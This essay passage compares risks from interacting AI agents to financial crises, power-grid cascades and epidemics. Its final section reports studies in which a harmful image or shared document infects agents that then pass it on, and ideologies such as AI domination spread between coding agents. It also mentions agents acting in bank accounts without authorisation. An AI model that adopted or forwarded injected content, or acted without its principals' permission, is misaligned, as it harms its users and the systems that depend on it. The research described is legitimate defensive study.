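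θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

For example, if c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, a market of humans collapses when its resilience is below 0.2. That threshold rises to 0.3 if half the traders are AI agents, and to 0.4 if all of them are. The agents make the market more fragile just by being better at leaving, since a trader who expects others to get out quickly has more reason to leave too.

The other two results concern information. If AI gives each trader a more accurate private estimate of θ, the threshold stays where it is, but fewer traders run needlessly from a sound system and nearly all run from an unsound one. Shared information is more dangerous because, when traders rely mostly on the same public data, a given level of resilience can lead to either calm or a run, depending on what they expect each other to do. A small amount of coordinated misinformation could then start a crisis.

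Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will make crises faster and more severe, and that events which used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Their equations show that crises can become more likely and runs more complete, but they include no measure of time or loss, so they don't show how quickly a crisis would unfold or how large the losses would be. The claim about speed relies on a separate, fairly convincing argument that the first to sell gets the best price and software can sell sooner than people can.

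The model also assumes that AI agents are rational maximisers, but the agents that stayed on the jammed road in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues were not. Such agents could run when they should stay, or the reverse. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that AI's decisions will be least reliable when they matter most, because AI learns from past data and every crisis is different in its details. They expect it to smooth out small disturbances and amplify large ones.

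Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England also warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. The bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that should show which features of an agent's design cause herding.

*Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Barr said that traders who use a few models with overlapping training data could all react to news in the same way. Agents might also move their owners' deposits automatically when they detect that a bank is in difficulty or that another bank pays more interest. The run on Silicon Valley Bank showed how little time a bank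 has when people move their deposits by phone.

Barr said that traders don't yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, and Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. The danger may be closer for deposits, because major banks told the Federal Reserve they had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of contacts in the Federal Reserve's latest survey named AI as a salient risk. But the fears that Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in the stock market if AI earnings slow down, so the survey is little evidence of concern about herds of agents.

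### Shared models and shared rules

If correlated agents are the problem, using a greater variety of models seems the obvious remedy. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, give a mathematical argument for it. They start from the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share lost in a default, and the amount lent. For an AI agent, these become the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", or how much the action affects.

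They then consider a fleet of agents with one underlying model. They measure the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or some other fixed share. A fault in the shared model hits every agent together, so this average can't fall below a certain floor, however large the fleet grows. This is the same idea as the r·s² in the formula above, applied to extreme losses instead of variance.

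A deliberate attack can be worse than an accident. If an attacker gains more when more agents run on the model, but the attack costs the same, a larger fleet is a more attractive target, and the floor rises with the fleet's size. Nagaraj and Lee also study faults that pass from agent to agent, which resemble epidemics more than fire sales.

They conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. For irreversible harm, they prove that no amount of detection can replace prevention. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action, so its practical importance depends on how many such actions are impossible to intercept. A bank that delays large payments for an hour, for example, can still stop them. The numbers in their examples are illustrative and do not estimate how high the floor is.

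Kohli tested the remedy in a simulation of AI-run wealth management and got a more complicated answer. Each simulated client has an agent that assesses 20 shares, chooses a portfolio and checks its risk every day. Half the agents follow a rule to reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten follow a rule to halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. Trades move prices, which feed into the next day's risk checks.

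In the worst 1% of cases, the agents pushed the whole market down over five days by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These drops were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days.

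Market-wide selling did not grow when more agents used the same model. Agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, so agents that think alike crowd into the same companies without selling the market as a whole. They sell everything together when their safety rules trigger at the same time. Replacing the actual mix of providers with ten equal ones made almost no difference to market-wide selling. Three changes to the rules together reduced it by 63%: setting different thresholds for different clients, spreading sales over five days, and capping the agents' share of trading on days of heavy selling.

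Concentration mattered a great deal when something went wrong with one provider. Kohli fed pessimistic misinformation to the agents on a single model, and the market fell 1.05% when the model's provider had 80% of clients and 0.19% when it had 10%. When the misinformation reached every provider, the market fell about 1.2% or 1.3% whether there were ten equal providers or one dominant one.

So Nagaraj and Lee's advice seems right for a fault or an attack inside one model, and Kohli's for an ordinary market shock that sets off everyone's rules. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor the danger by counting how many firms use each model. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, the concentration of providers did not help predict how much market-wide selling would follow. An index of the volatility of the agents' combined trades and its effect on prices explained 56% of the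 variation in selling.

Kohli also replayed real share prices from past crises and added agents that managed 10% of the market. In the fast crash of early 2020, when the 20 shares lost 39.7%, the agents made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slower crash of 2008, when the shares lost 67.8%, the agents made the fall 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began to buy again before the bottom. Agents that worsen fast crashes and slightly soften slow ones seem fairly harmless, since slow crashes do most of the lasting damage.

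The replay can't really establish that, though. The simulated clients invest only their own money, so nobody faces a demand from a lender, and the agents' sales can't bankrupt a bank and so change what happens next. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the other investors are represented only by a formula for how prices respond to trades. Kohli notes that large-scale data on real agents' trades do not yet exist. The simulation is most useful for showing that two populations can behave very differently in a crisis even when opinions are equally similar within each.

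### Where AI agents differ from investors

The early steps of a financial crisis match agent ecosystems quite well. Agents share models and make correlated mistakes, and in experiments they have crowded onto the same road and into the same job queue. The steps that determine how long a crisis lasts match much less well.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money, is the most important difference. Danielsson and Uthemann list it among three weaknesses behind every financial crisis, along with the rush for cash under stress and the difficulty of seeing who owes what to whom. An AI agent has no debts of its own. It can trigger a fire sale if it trades for a heavily indebted hedge fund, but the same agent would do much less harm managing the savings of people who owe nothing. The size of the failure would depend mainly on the finances of the agents' owners, which studying the agents won't reveal.

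Financial systems also have a lender of last resort, usually the central bank, which lends to sound banks when nobody else will. If depositors trust it, they have less reason to run. Central banks prefer to decide on such loans case by case, and Danielsson and Uthemann fear that this would be too slow in a run by AI agents. They propose emergency lending that starts automatically once prices have fallen by a set amount. Agents that account for this lending would have no reason to bet on a deeper fall.

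No lender can do the same for a hospital whose scheduling agents have failed, because the hospital isn't short of cash. The nearest equivalent is spare capacity. Breeden suggests that banks might need completely separate backup systems, or a way for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in 2022. Most users of AI agents have neither, so a failure outside finance could last longer than we would expect from its mechanism alone.

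Trading halts are the third safeguard. US exchanges pause all trading in shares when the market falls 7% in a day. This gives people time to think, and it works because nearly all trades go through a few exchanges that can close together. But traders may rush to sell before a halt begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it had been triggered twice and the regulator had acknowledged this effect. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems could be better than people at anticipating halts and getting around them by trading in other markets.

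Agents that book appointments, write code or order supplies don't all operate through one venue that somebody can close. Their provider could switch off a model for all its users, and Breeden mentions kill switches as an option for trading. But an investor usually loses little by waiting an hour, while a hospital or warehouse that depends on agents might suffer more from the halt than from the original fault.

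Agents outside finance are safer partly because they don't hold assets with a common market price, so one agent's loss doesn't automatically reduce the value of what another owns. Common exposure can still produce a large loss, but no fire sale multiplies it. The July 2024 outage cost about $5.4 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. That was roughly the sum of many separate losses, because no company's crash forced another company to sell anything.

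Financial losses can be absorbed in a way that other losses can't. Banks must keep capital, which is money from their owners that covers losses before depositors suffer. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital has no equivalent for the harm that AI agents do. Money set aside can compensate a patient who received the wrong treatment, but it can't undo the treatment.

### What past financial crises cost

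The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was largely over within about half an hour. According to US regulators, it began when an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. The program sold faster when trading volume was higher. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many algorithms then stopped offering to trade. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was about 9% below the previous day's close.

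The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The flash crash reached the fifth step of a financial crisis, in which prices fall for lack of buyers. It went no further because few investors had debts that forced them to sell, and nothing had happened to the companies whose shares they owned.

By 2008, banks and funds had borrowed heavily to buy securities that depended on American mortgages. The losses were real because many homeowners could not repay, and each forced sale weakened the next lender. The S&P 500 fell 57% from its peak and took five and a half years to recover. The fall was about six times as deep as the flash crash and lasted roughly 100,000 times as long.

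Share prices are a poor measure of harm, since a fall in prices is partly a transfer from sellers to later buyers. The standard database of banking crises, which Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia compiled for the International Monetary Fund, uses lost output instead. It covers 151 crises between 1970 and 2017. For each crisis, Laeven and Valencia extend the country's pre-crisis output trend, then add up the shortfall over the first year of the crisis and the next three years. The median loss was about 35% of a year's output in rich countries and 14% in the others.

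| Precedent | How long it lasted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About half an hour | No measurable loss of output |
| Share crash, October 1987 | About two years until prices recovered | A fifth of share values in a day, but no recession |
| US banking crisis from 2007 | Several years | About 30% of a year's output |
| Thailand from 1997, Ireland from 2008 | Several years | More than 100% of a year's output |
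| Great Depression, United States | Output below its 1929 level until 1936 | About 100% of a year's output |

The figures for banking crises may be too high if output before the crisis was growing at a rate that couldn't last, which was probably true in Ireland. The figure for the Great Depression is too low by comparison, because it adds up how far US output was below its 1929 level in each year from 1930 to 1935 and leaves out the growth that would otherwise have occurred. At the worst point, output was down by about 26% and a quarter of workers were unemployed.

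Financial precedents alone therefore imply a bound anywhere from almost nothing to more than a year of a country's output. People who expect failures among AI agents to be brief often have something like the flash crash in mind, which is natural because it involved algorithms and unfolded at machine speed. It is a good guide to agents that trade shares for owners without much debt, on exchanges that can pause trading. If agents trade for indebted funds or move deposits between banks, the banking crises are more relevant and the bound is far higher.

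The record of financial crises also includes rescues. Between 1930 and 1933, about 9,000 American banks failed while the Federal Reserve did little to help them. After 2007, central banks and governments lent and guaranteed enormous sums, which is probably one reason the United States did not have a second Great Depression. Treating recent banking crises as an upper limit on the harm AI agents could cause therefore assumes that somebody will be ready and able to intervene in time.

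## Power-grid cascades: load passed on from failed parts

In a fire sale, a struggling fund harms others by pushing down prices. On a power grid, a failed part harms others by leaving them more electricity to carry. Large blackouts usually develop like this:

1. A transmission line fails, for example because it touches a tree.
2. The electricity that it carried flows through other lines instead.
3. Some of those lines now carry more than they safely can, and automatic switches disconnect them before they overheat.
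4. Their load moves to the remaining lines, and some of these disconnect too.
5. Whole areas lose their connection to enough power stations, and the lights go out.

In a cascade, each failure raises the chance of further failures. On 14 August 2003, three major lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees within about 40 minutes, while a software fault kept the alarms in the local control room from working. Smaller lines took on the load and began to fail. Shortly after 4 p.m. another major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes much of the northeastern United States and Ontario had no power. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, report that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight states and two provinces.

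The next line to fail is often far from the last one. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) covers 14 years of line failures at one North American utility. When one round of failures led to another, the new failure was on the same line in 23% of cases, on a neighbouring line in 17%, and farther away in 60%. Half of these steps were longer than 100 miles.

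### How large a cascade gets

A rough estimate of a cascade's size needs only one number, k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If k is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − k) failures, including itself, as in a price spiral. This is 2 failures if k is 0.5, and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, a real cascade might stop only when it runs out of lines or somebody intervenes.

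Most cascades are smaller than the average, and a few are far larger. In the approximation that Dobson and colleagues use, the chance of exactly r failures falls fairly slowly, as r to the power −1.5, up to a size of about 1/(k − 1 − ln k), and exponentially beyond it. That size is about 5 failures if k is 0.5, 190 if k is 0.9, and 20,000 if k is 0.99. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the average cascade 5 times as large, but the worst plausible ones nearly 40 times as large.

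The utility's records contain 10,942 automatic line outages. If outages less than an hour apart count as one cascade, there were 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped after the first round. The cascades averaged 1.64 outages each, which corresponds to a k of at most 0.39, since some began with several outages at once.

The value of k isn't fixed at 0.39. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) found in the same records that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. By Dobson's fitted formula, the chance of another round is about 17% after the first round, 38% after the second and 82% after the tenth. About one cascade in 200 reaches ten rounds, and about one in 27 during storms. If the chance had stayed at 17%, only about one in ten million would get that far. Someone who applied a k measured from small failures to large ones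 would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The estimate also depends on what one counts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) modelled failed lines, lost load and cut-off substations together, and found stronger propagation than analyses that counted only one of these. An analyst who counted only crashed agents, and not the jobs they dropped or the queues they left behind, could likewise underestimate how strongly failures propagate.

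### Whether grids drift towards their limits

Cascades are much worse when k is near 1, so it matters how close to their limits grids usually run. Dobson and colleagues argue that grids tend to drift towards a critical point, the level of loading at which large cascades suddenly become much more likely. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, and it makes economic sense to let demand grow instead of building more capacity. When the grid runs too close to its limits, blackouts become common and engineers strengthen the lines involved. These two pressures balance near the critical point.

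In their simulation of this process, demand grew steadily and each blackout led to upgrades of the lines that had failed. The average load on a line settled at about 70% of its limit, and the sizes of the simulated blackouts resembled those of real ones. Preventing small failures reduced the number of small blackouts but eventually increased the number of large ones. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and makes a huge fire more likely.

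Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) give some direct evidence for the idea in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*. They found that 15 years of North American blackouts had a pattern like that of a simulated sandpile, where falling grains steepen the pile until it is always close to an avalanche. Large blackouts were much more common than they would be if failures were independent, and blackouts far apart in time were moderately correlated.

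With 22 years of data, the correlations look weaker. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, measured them with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with no memory and higher if large blackouts tend to follow large ones. The exponent was 0.60 to 0.62 for the eastern grid and 0.46 to 0.53 for the western grid. This mildly supports drift in the eastern grid but doesn't settle the question for the western one.

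In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005), Weron and Simonsen objected that the times between blackouts do not fit a self-organising system. Carreras and colleagues reply that those times mostly reflect storms and other triggers, which are separate from the grid's response to them. The reply seems right, but it only answers the objection and adds no evidence that the grid is self-organising. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) adds that the way utilities allocate maintenance may explain the durations of outages better than drift does.

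A more serious challenge is that large blackouts may have a simpler cause, the uneven sizes of cities. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) point out that a few cities are vastly larger than the rest, and that when a cascade cuts off part of the grid, the number of people affected depends mostly on the largest city involved. US blackouts and US cities have very similar size distributions. In simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved only one disconnection of an area, even under heavy load, so the harm came in one big step rather than many small ones.

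If this is correct, adding spare capacity would make large blackouts only modestly rarer. Among AI agents, the size of a failure would depend less on how many steps it spread through than on whether it reached one of the few providers that serve a large share of all agents.

Agent ecosystems may drift towards their limits, but for now this is only a reasonable guess, because nobody has a long record of the load on agents' computing services. Idle computers cost money, so companies have a similar reason to use up spare capacity, and agents are good at finding uses for it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the agents that shared a server kept overloading it.

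### When agents move their work

Among AI agents, load means work, such as requests, database queries or computing jobs. Suppose five companies of equal size rent out computers over the internet, and each runs at 85% of capacity. If one fails and its customers' agents move all their work to the other four, those four would need 106% of their capacity. If the overload brings down a second company, the last three would need 142%. If all five had started at 70%, one failure would raise the other four to only 88%, but a second would still overload the last three.

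*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical failure of this kind in July 2028. A minor bug disables a major cloud provider, and many companies' agents automatically start up servers at its competitors. The competitors' agents treat the surge in requests as a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down service for existing ones. Companies switch to servers on their own premises, which raises demand for electricity. Agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts, and hundreds of people die.

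The essay calls this scenario fiction. The step from overloaded clouds to blackouts looks weak, because moving work mostly shifts electricity demand instead of adding to it. The earlier steps are more believable, since ordinary software has already done something similar.

On 1 September 2009, Google took a few Gmail servers offline for routine maintenance. According to the company, this slightly overloaded some of the machines that direct users' requests, and they stopped accepting traffic. Their traffic went to the other machines, and within minutes nearly all of them were overloaded. Most users could not open Gmail's website for about 100 minutes, until engineers added capacity. Power-grid cascades happen in almost the same way, as load from failed parts overloads the parts still working.

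Retries and automatic failover (switching to a backup when something seems broken) also worsened the Amazon outage of October 2025. A fault in Amazon's software erased the internet address of an important database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had such a backlog that tasks expired before they finished and went back into the queue. Later, faulty health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off automatic failover. The disruption lasted about 14 hours.

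Neither company blamed AI agents for its cascade. The two cascades are good evidence that redistributed work can overwhelm computer systems, but weaker evidence that the overload would spread between competing companies, because each took place inside a single company's systems.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a scenario in which AI agents manage a power grid, from home batteries to international electricity trading. The agents learn to coordinate through signals that people can't interpret. When a malfunction, or an attacker who has worked out the signals, disrupts this coordination, overloads spread through the grid. Earlier in the scenario, trading agents react to an optimistic forecast for renewable power, copy each other's purchases and create a price bubble.

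Most of this scenario concerns markets and communication, and load redistribution appears only near the end, as a known property of grids. The more direct danger is that agents could all change their demand at once. For example, if agents in a million homes each began charging a battery at 5 kilowatts when the price dropped, demand would jump by 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. This could cause an ordinary blackout, and past blackouts are a very good precedent for that.

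A series of outages in November 2026 led to speculation about AI, but it is not an example of either scenario. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Within a week, systems also failed at other organizations, including the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that neither AI nor agents had caused it.

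AI played an indirect part in one case, the NSA outage. The director of national intelligence attributed it to urgent repairs of security flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a widely used programming language. That is a danger of hurried updates, but there is no sign that one organisation's failure moved load to the next.

### How agents differ from power lines

Electricity divides among the available lines according to physical laws, even when that overloads some of them. An agent that sees a crowded provider can instead wait, drop less important work or try another provider. Waiting is especially valuable because a grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, while a report an agent planned to write at noon can often wait until evening.

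Choice can also make a cascade worse. Agents may choose the same provider when they reroute their work, as they crowded onto the same road in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. They might also reserve capacity at several providers and so use it up before anyone needs it. Choice also makes failures harder to predict, because no equation describes where thousands of companies' agents will send their work. Grid engineers, by contrast, can calculate where the electricity will go if any given line fails, and they normally run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single major part.

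Unlike electricity on a failed line, work can also multiply. If a program retries a failed request up to three times, one request can become four. In a chain of three such programs, each calling the next, a single request from a user can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the service at the bottom. Agents that delegate to other agents form such chains. Anthropic's experiment with job queues, where the agents' programs kept repeating their requests, suggests how large this effect can get.

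Grids have strong protection against cascades. Devices called relays detect dangerous conditions and disconnect equipment within a fraction of a second, and others cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) found that outages of many lines in quick succession are rare at the utility it studied. Outages involving twice as many lines are about 17 times less frequent.

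Software has close equivalents to these grid protections, such as limits on the number of requests a customer can make, and programs that wait longer after each failed attempt before trying again. These can work very well within one company. Across an agent ecosystem, however, each provider can protect only itself. Unlike a disconnected power line, an agent that one provider turns away may look for another provider and take its work there.

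Protective devices can spread a failure as well as stop it. The fast phase of the 2003 blackout began when a relay disconnected a line that had no short circuit, because heavy current and low voltage together resembled one. A relay did much the same on the line whose loss started India's blackout of 30 July 2012. The cloud providers' agents in the 2028 scenario make a similar error when they treat a surge of customers as an attack. This may be the most useful lesson from grids, because the error is plausible, has happened repeatedly, and one can test agents for it before they go into use.

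### What blackouts have cost

| Blackout | People in the affected area | Time to restore power | Cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | 50 million | Up to four days in parts of the US | $4–10 billion in the US | About 90 excess deaths in New York City |
| India, July 2012 | More than 600 million | Mostly within a day | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million | Mostly within a day | About €1.6 billion in Spain, by an early estimate | At least eight linked deaths |

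The figure for India includes everyone who lived in the affected states, many of whom had no electricity even before the blackout. The deaths in Spain and Portugal are those that officials or the press connected with the blackout, for example from generator fumes. Counting deaths this way usually finds fewer than comparing the total with the normal death rate, as the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell did to estimate 90 excess deaths in New York City. At the city's rate, the whole area affected by the 2003 blackout would have had about 560.

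The Iberian blackout also had a somewhat different mechanism. Voltage rose too high, protective systems disconnected power stations, and without those stations the voltage rose further. This cascade didn't depend on lines taking over load from failed lines.

These cases imply an upper bound of several hundred million people without power for a day or so, or tens of millions for a few days. The bound on duration is low partly because protection systems disconnect equipment before it burns out. Nesti and colleagues note that extremely long blackouts are much rarer than extremely large ones.

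Power outages aren't guaranteed to be short. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas's grid operator cut power to millions of homes, some for days, to prevent an uncontrolled collapse. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold. The operator later said the grid had come within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks or longer.

Researchers have also measured how quickly blackouts become rarer as they get larger. The chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power −a, where a is called the tail exponent. A smaller a means more extreme worst cases.

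| Data on North American or US blackouts | Measure of size | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues, 1984–2006 | Customers without power | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Carreras and colleagues, 1984–2006 | Power lost | 1.16 ± 0.10 |
| Nesti and colleagues, 2002–2018 | Customers without power | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Other estimates for customers, from overlapping data, are 1.14 and 1.3. They differ partly because of the years covered, corrections to the records, and the size at which researchers start the tail.

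The value of a matters a great deal for the worst cases. If a is 1.31, raising the size threshold tenfold makes blackouts above it about 20 times rarer, but if a is 0.82, it makes them only about 7 times rarer. With the lower value, large blackouts do more total harm than small ones, assuming that harm is proportional to the number of customers affected. Some models instead predict that nearly all blackouts will be either tiny or enormous. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, show that the same kind of model can produce either a power law or this split, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. If failures in agent ecosystems were split in this way, a long record of small failures would give little warning of a large one.

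The rule for large blackouts holds only up to a certain size because, as Carreras and colleagues point out, no blackout can be larger than an interconnection, the set of lines and power stations that operate together. North America has several, which is why the 2003 blackout could not spread to California or most of Texas. An AI provider may serve customers on every continent through the same system, and agents can move work between providers anywhere, so a past blackout's size is a poor guide to how many people a failure among agents could reach.

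## Epidemics: copying from host to host

When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, but the total load stays the same. A disease has no such fixed total. Someone who passes on the flu still has it, so one case can become two and then four, and the epidemic runs short only of people to infect. It usually spreads like this:

1. An infected person comes into contact with somebody who can catch the disease.
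2. The virus or bacterium passes to that person, with some probability.
3. It multiplies there, and the new host is infectious for some days or weeks.
4. The host recovers, often with some immunity, or dies.
5. The epidemic slows as infectious people meet fewer people who can still catch the disease.

### How far a disease spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects. (This R is different from the reach in H = R × S × D.) It equals the number of contacts per day, times the chance of transmission per contact, times the number of infectious days. With 10 contacts a day, a 2% chance per contact and 10 infectious days, R is 2. As with k in a power-grid cascade, an outbreak dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1.

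R also gives a rough idea of how many people catch the disease before the epidemic ends. Let z be their share of a population of N people. Each infected person infects any given other person with a probability of about R/N, and there are zN infected people over the whole epidemic. The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − R/N)^(zN), which is close to exp(−R·z) when N is large. The people who escape make up 1 − z of the population, so

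z = 1 − exp(−R·z).

About 18% of people catch the disease if R is 1.1, 42% if R is 1.3, 80% if R is 2 and 94% if R is 3. A small change in R therefore affects the share infected much more when R is just above 1 than when it is well above 2.

The equation assumes that people mix at random, stay immune after recovering and don't change their behaviour when they hear about the disease. If they can catch it again straight after recovering, the epidemic has no final size. In the simplest model of that kind, the share of people infected at any one time settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 50% if R is 2.

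Random mixing can be a particularly bad assumption. In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani worked out what happens when some hosts have far more contacts than others. Let λ be the rate at which an infected host passes the infection along one connection, divided by the rate at which it recovers. If every host has k contacts, the infection can persist when λ is above 1/k. If contacts vary, the threshold is instead

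⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

the average number of contacts divided by the average of its square. The square gives a lot of weight to hubs, hosts with very many contacts, because a hub is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more hosts.

For example, suppose 990 out of 1,000 agents have 4 contacts each and the other 10 have 400. The average is about 8. If every agent had that many, the threshold would be about 0.13, but with the 10 hubs it is about 0.005, some 25 times lower. In the most unequal networks, the average squared number of contacts keeps growing as the network grows, so the threshold falls towards zero.

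When the threshold is low, a weak infection can survive for a long time around the hubs while most of the network stays healthy. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this to explain why computer viruses lingered at low levels long after antivirus software could remove them. Hubs also make an infection easier to control if one knows where they are, because protecting a few hubs limits the infection far more than protecting the same number of hosts at random.

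### Harmful content that passes between agents

A piece of text or an image can change an AI agent's behaviour and lead it to send the same content to other agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024), an early demonstration, simulated up to one million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can interpret images. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image from its memory and asked a question about it. The researchers put one harmful image in one agent's memory and did nothing more. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents had the image and were behaving harmfully.

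The mathematics is the same as for a disease that people can catch repeatedly. Let β be the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it questions, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Only half the agents ask questions in each round, so the infected share c changes by

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

per round. The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the number of rounds it needs to reach a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. With β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Size is thus little protection if agents mix freely, although a round could be a minute or a day depending on how often agents meet.

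LLaVA-1.5 is long out of date, and Gu and colleagues made spreading easy by having all the agents use the same model and talk to strangers at random. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an experiment with newer models and much less contact between agents. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not message each other. The harmful content could travel only in documents that people shared for ordinary reasons, such as a report that one assistant wrote and another later read.

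In 36 small settings with 3 to 12 assistants, a single harmful document still infected an average of 38% of assistants when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In three larger settings with 30 assistants, where three assistants received a harmful document at the start, it reached 60–80% of the assistants on Luna and 90–100% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Assistants that caught the content early in the larger runs infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. For that range of R, with a tenth of the population infected at the start, the final-size equation predicts that the content will reach 57% to 85% of the population. The observed range across all four models was 60% to 100%, so the equation does fairly well for one meant for large populations. It doesn't predict speed, however, and the spread was slower than in Gu and colleagues' simulation. The number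 of infected assistants grew by about one every two time steps instead of doubling, because assistants rarely came across an infected document. When they read one, they adopted its content 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Transmission in the experiment was also concentrated in hubs. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run. A single document could also be a hub, much like a contaminated well. One written by a DeepSeek assistant kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through others, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run.

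Some of the more alarming numbers are projections. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often one agent infected another, then assumed that every agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. At success rates of 40% to 84%, each infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle, so infections would approach their peak in seven or eight cycles with the most compliant model. Even with the most resistant model, and with monitoring that cleans up 5% of infected agents per cycle, infections would level off at about 95% of agents.

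One agent causes those 2.0 to 4.2 infections in a single cycle. Over the whole time an agent stays infected, *AgentWorm*'s formula gives an R of 21 to 32, higher than for measles. By the same formula, monitoring would have to clean up two-thirds of infected agents every cycle to stop an outbreak on the most resistant model. I give these figures much less weight than the ones from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because they depend on every agent having five contacts per cycle, and hardly any real assistants mix like that.

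Harmful content also seems to spread less easily than harmless content. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread ideologies through a team of six coding agents by instructing one agent to win over the rest. The belief that the welfare of AI systems matters spread with every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not write it to memory. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4 or either of the two Claude models. Much less spread when the first agent could talk to only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

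Some evidence comes from outside academic experiments, but none of it shows an epidemic. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated testing system found content that led an agent to copy it into outgoing emails, files and code comments. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and its published examples involve one agent copying the content, not a chain of agents passing it on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The posts show that people or agents are trying to direct AI readers, but not how many readers obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

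### Immunity and identical hosts

People who recover from measles rarely catch it again, but an agent that recovers may have no such protection. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic model to agent sessions, which can recover by correcting themselves or by being isolated or reset. A reset session can be infected again, since the underlying model hasn't changed. In the document experiment, wiping an assistant's memory therefore did not end an outbreak while infected documents were still circulating.

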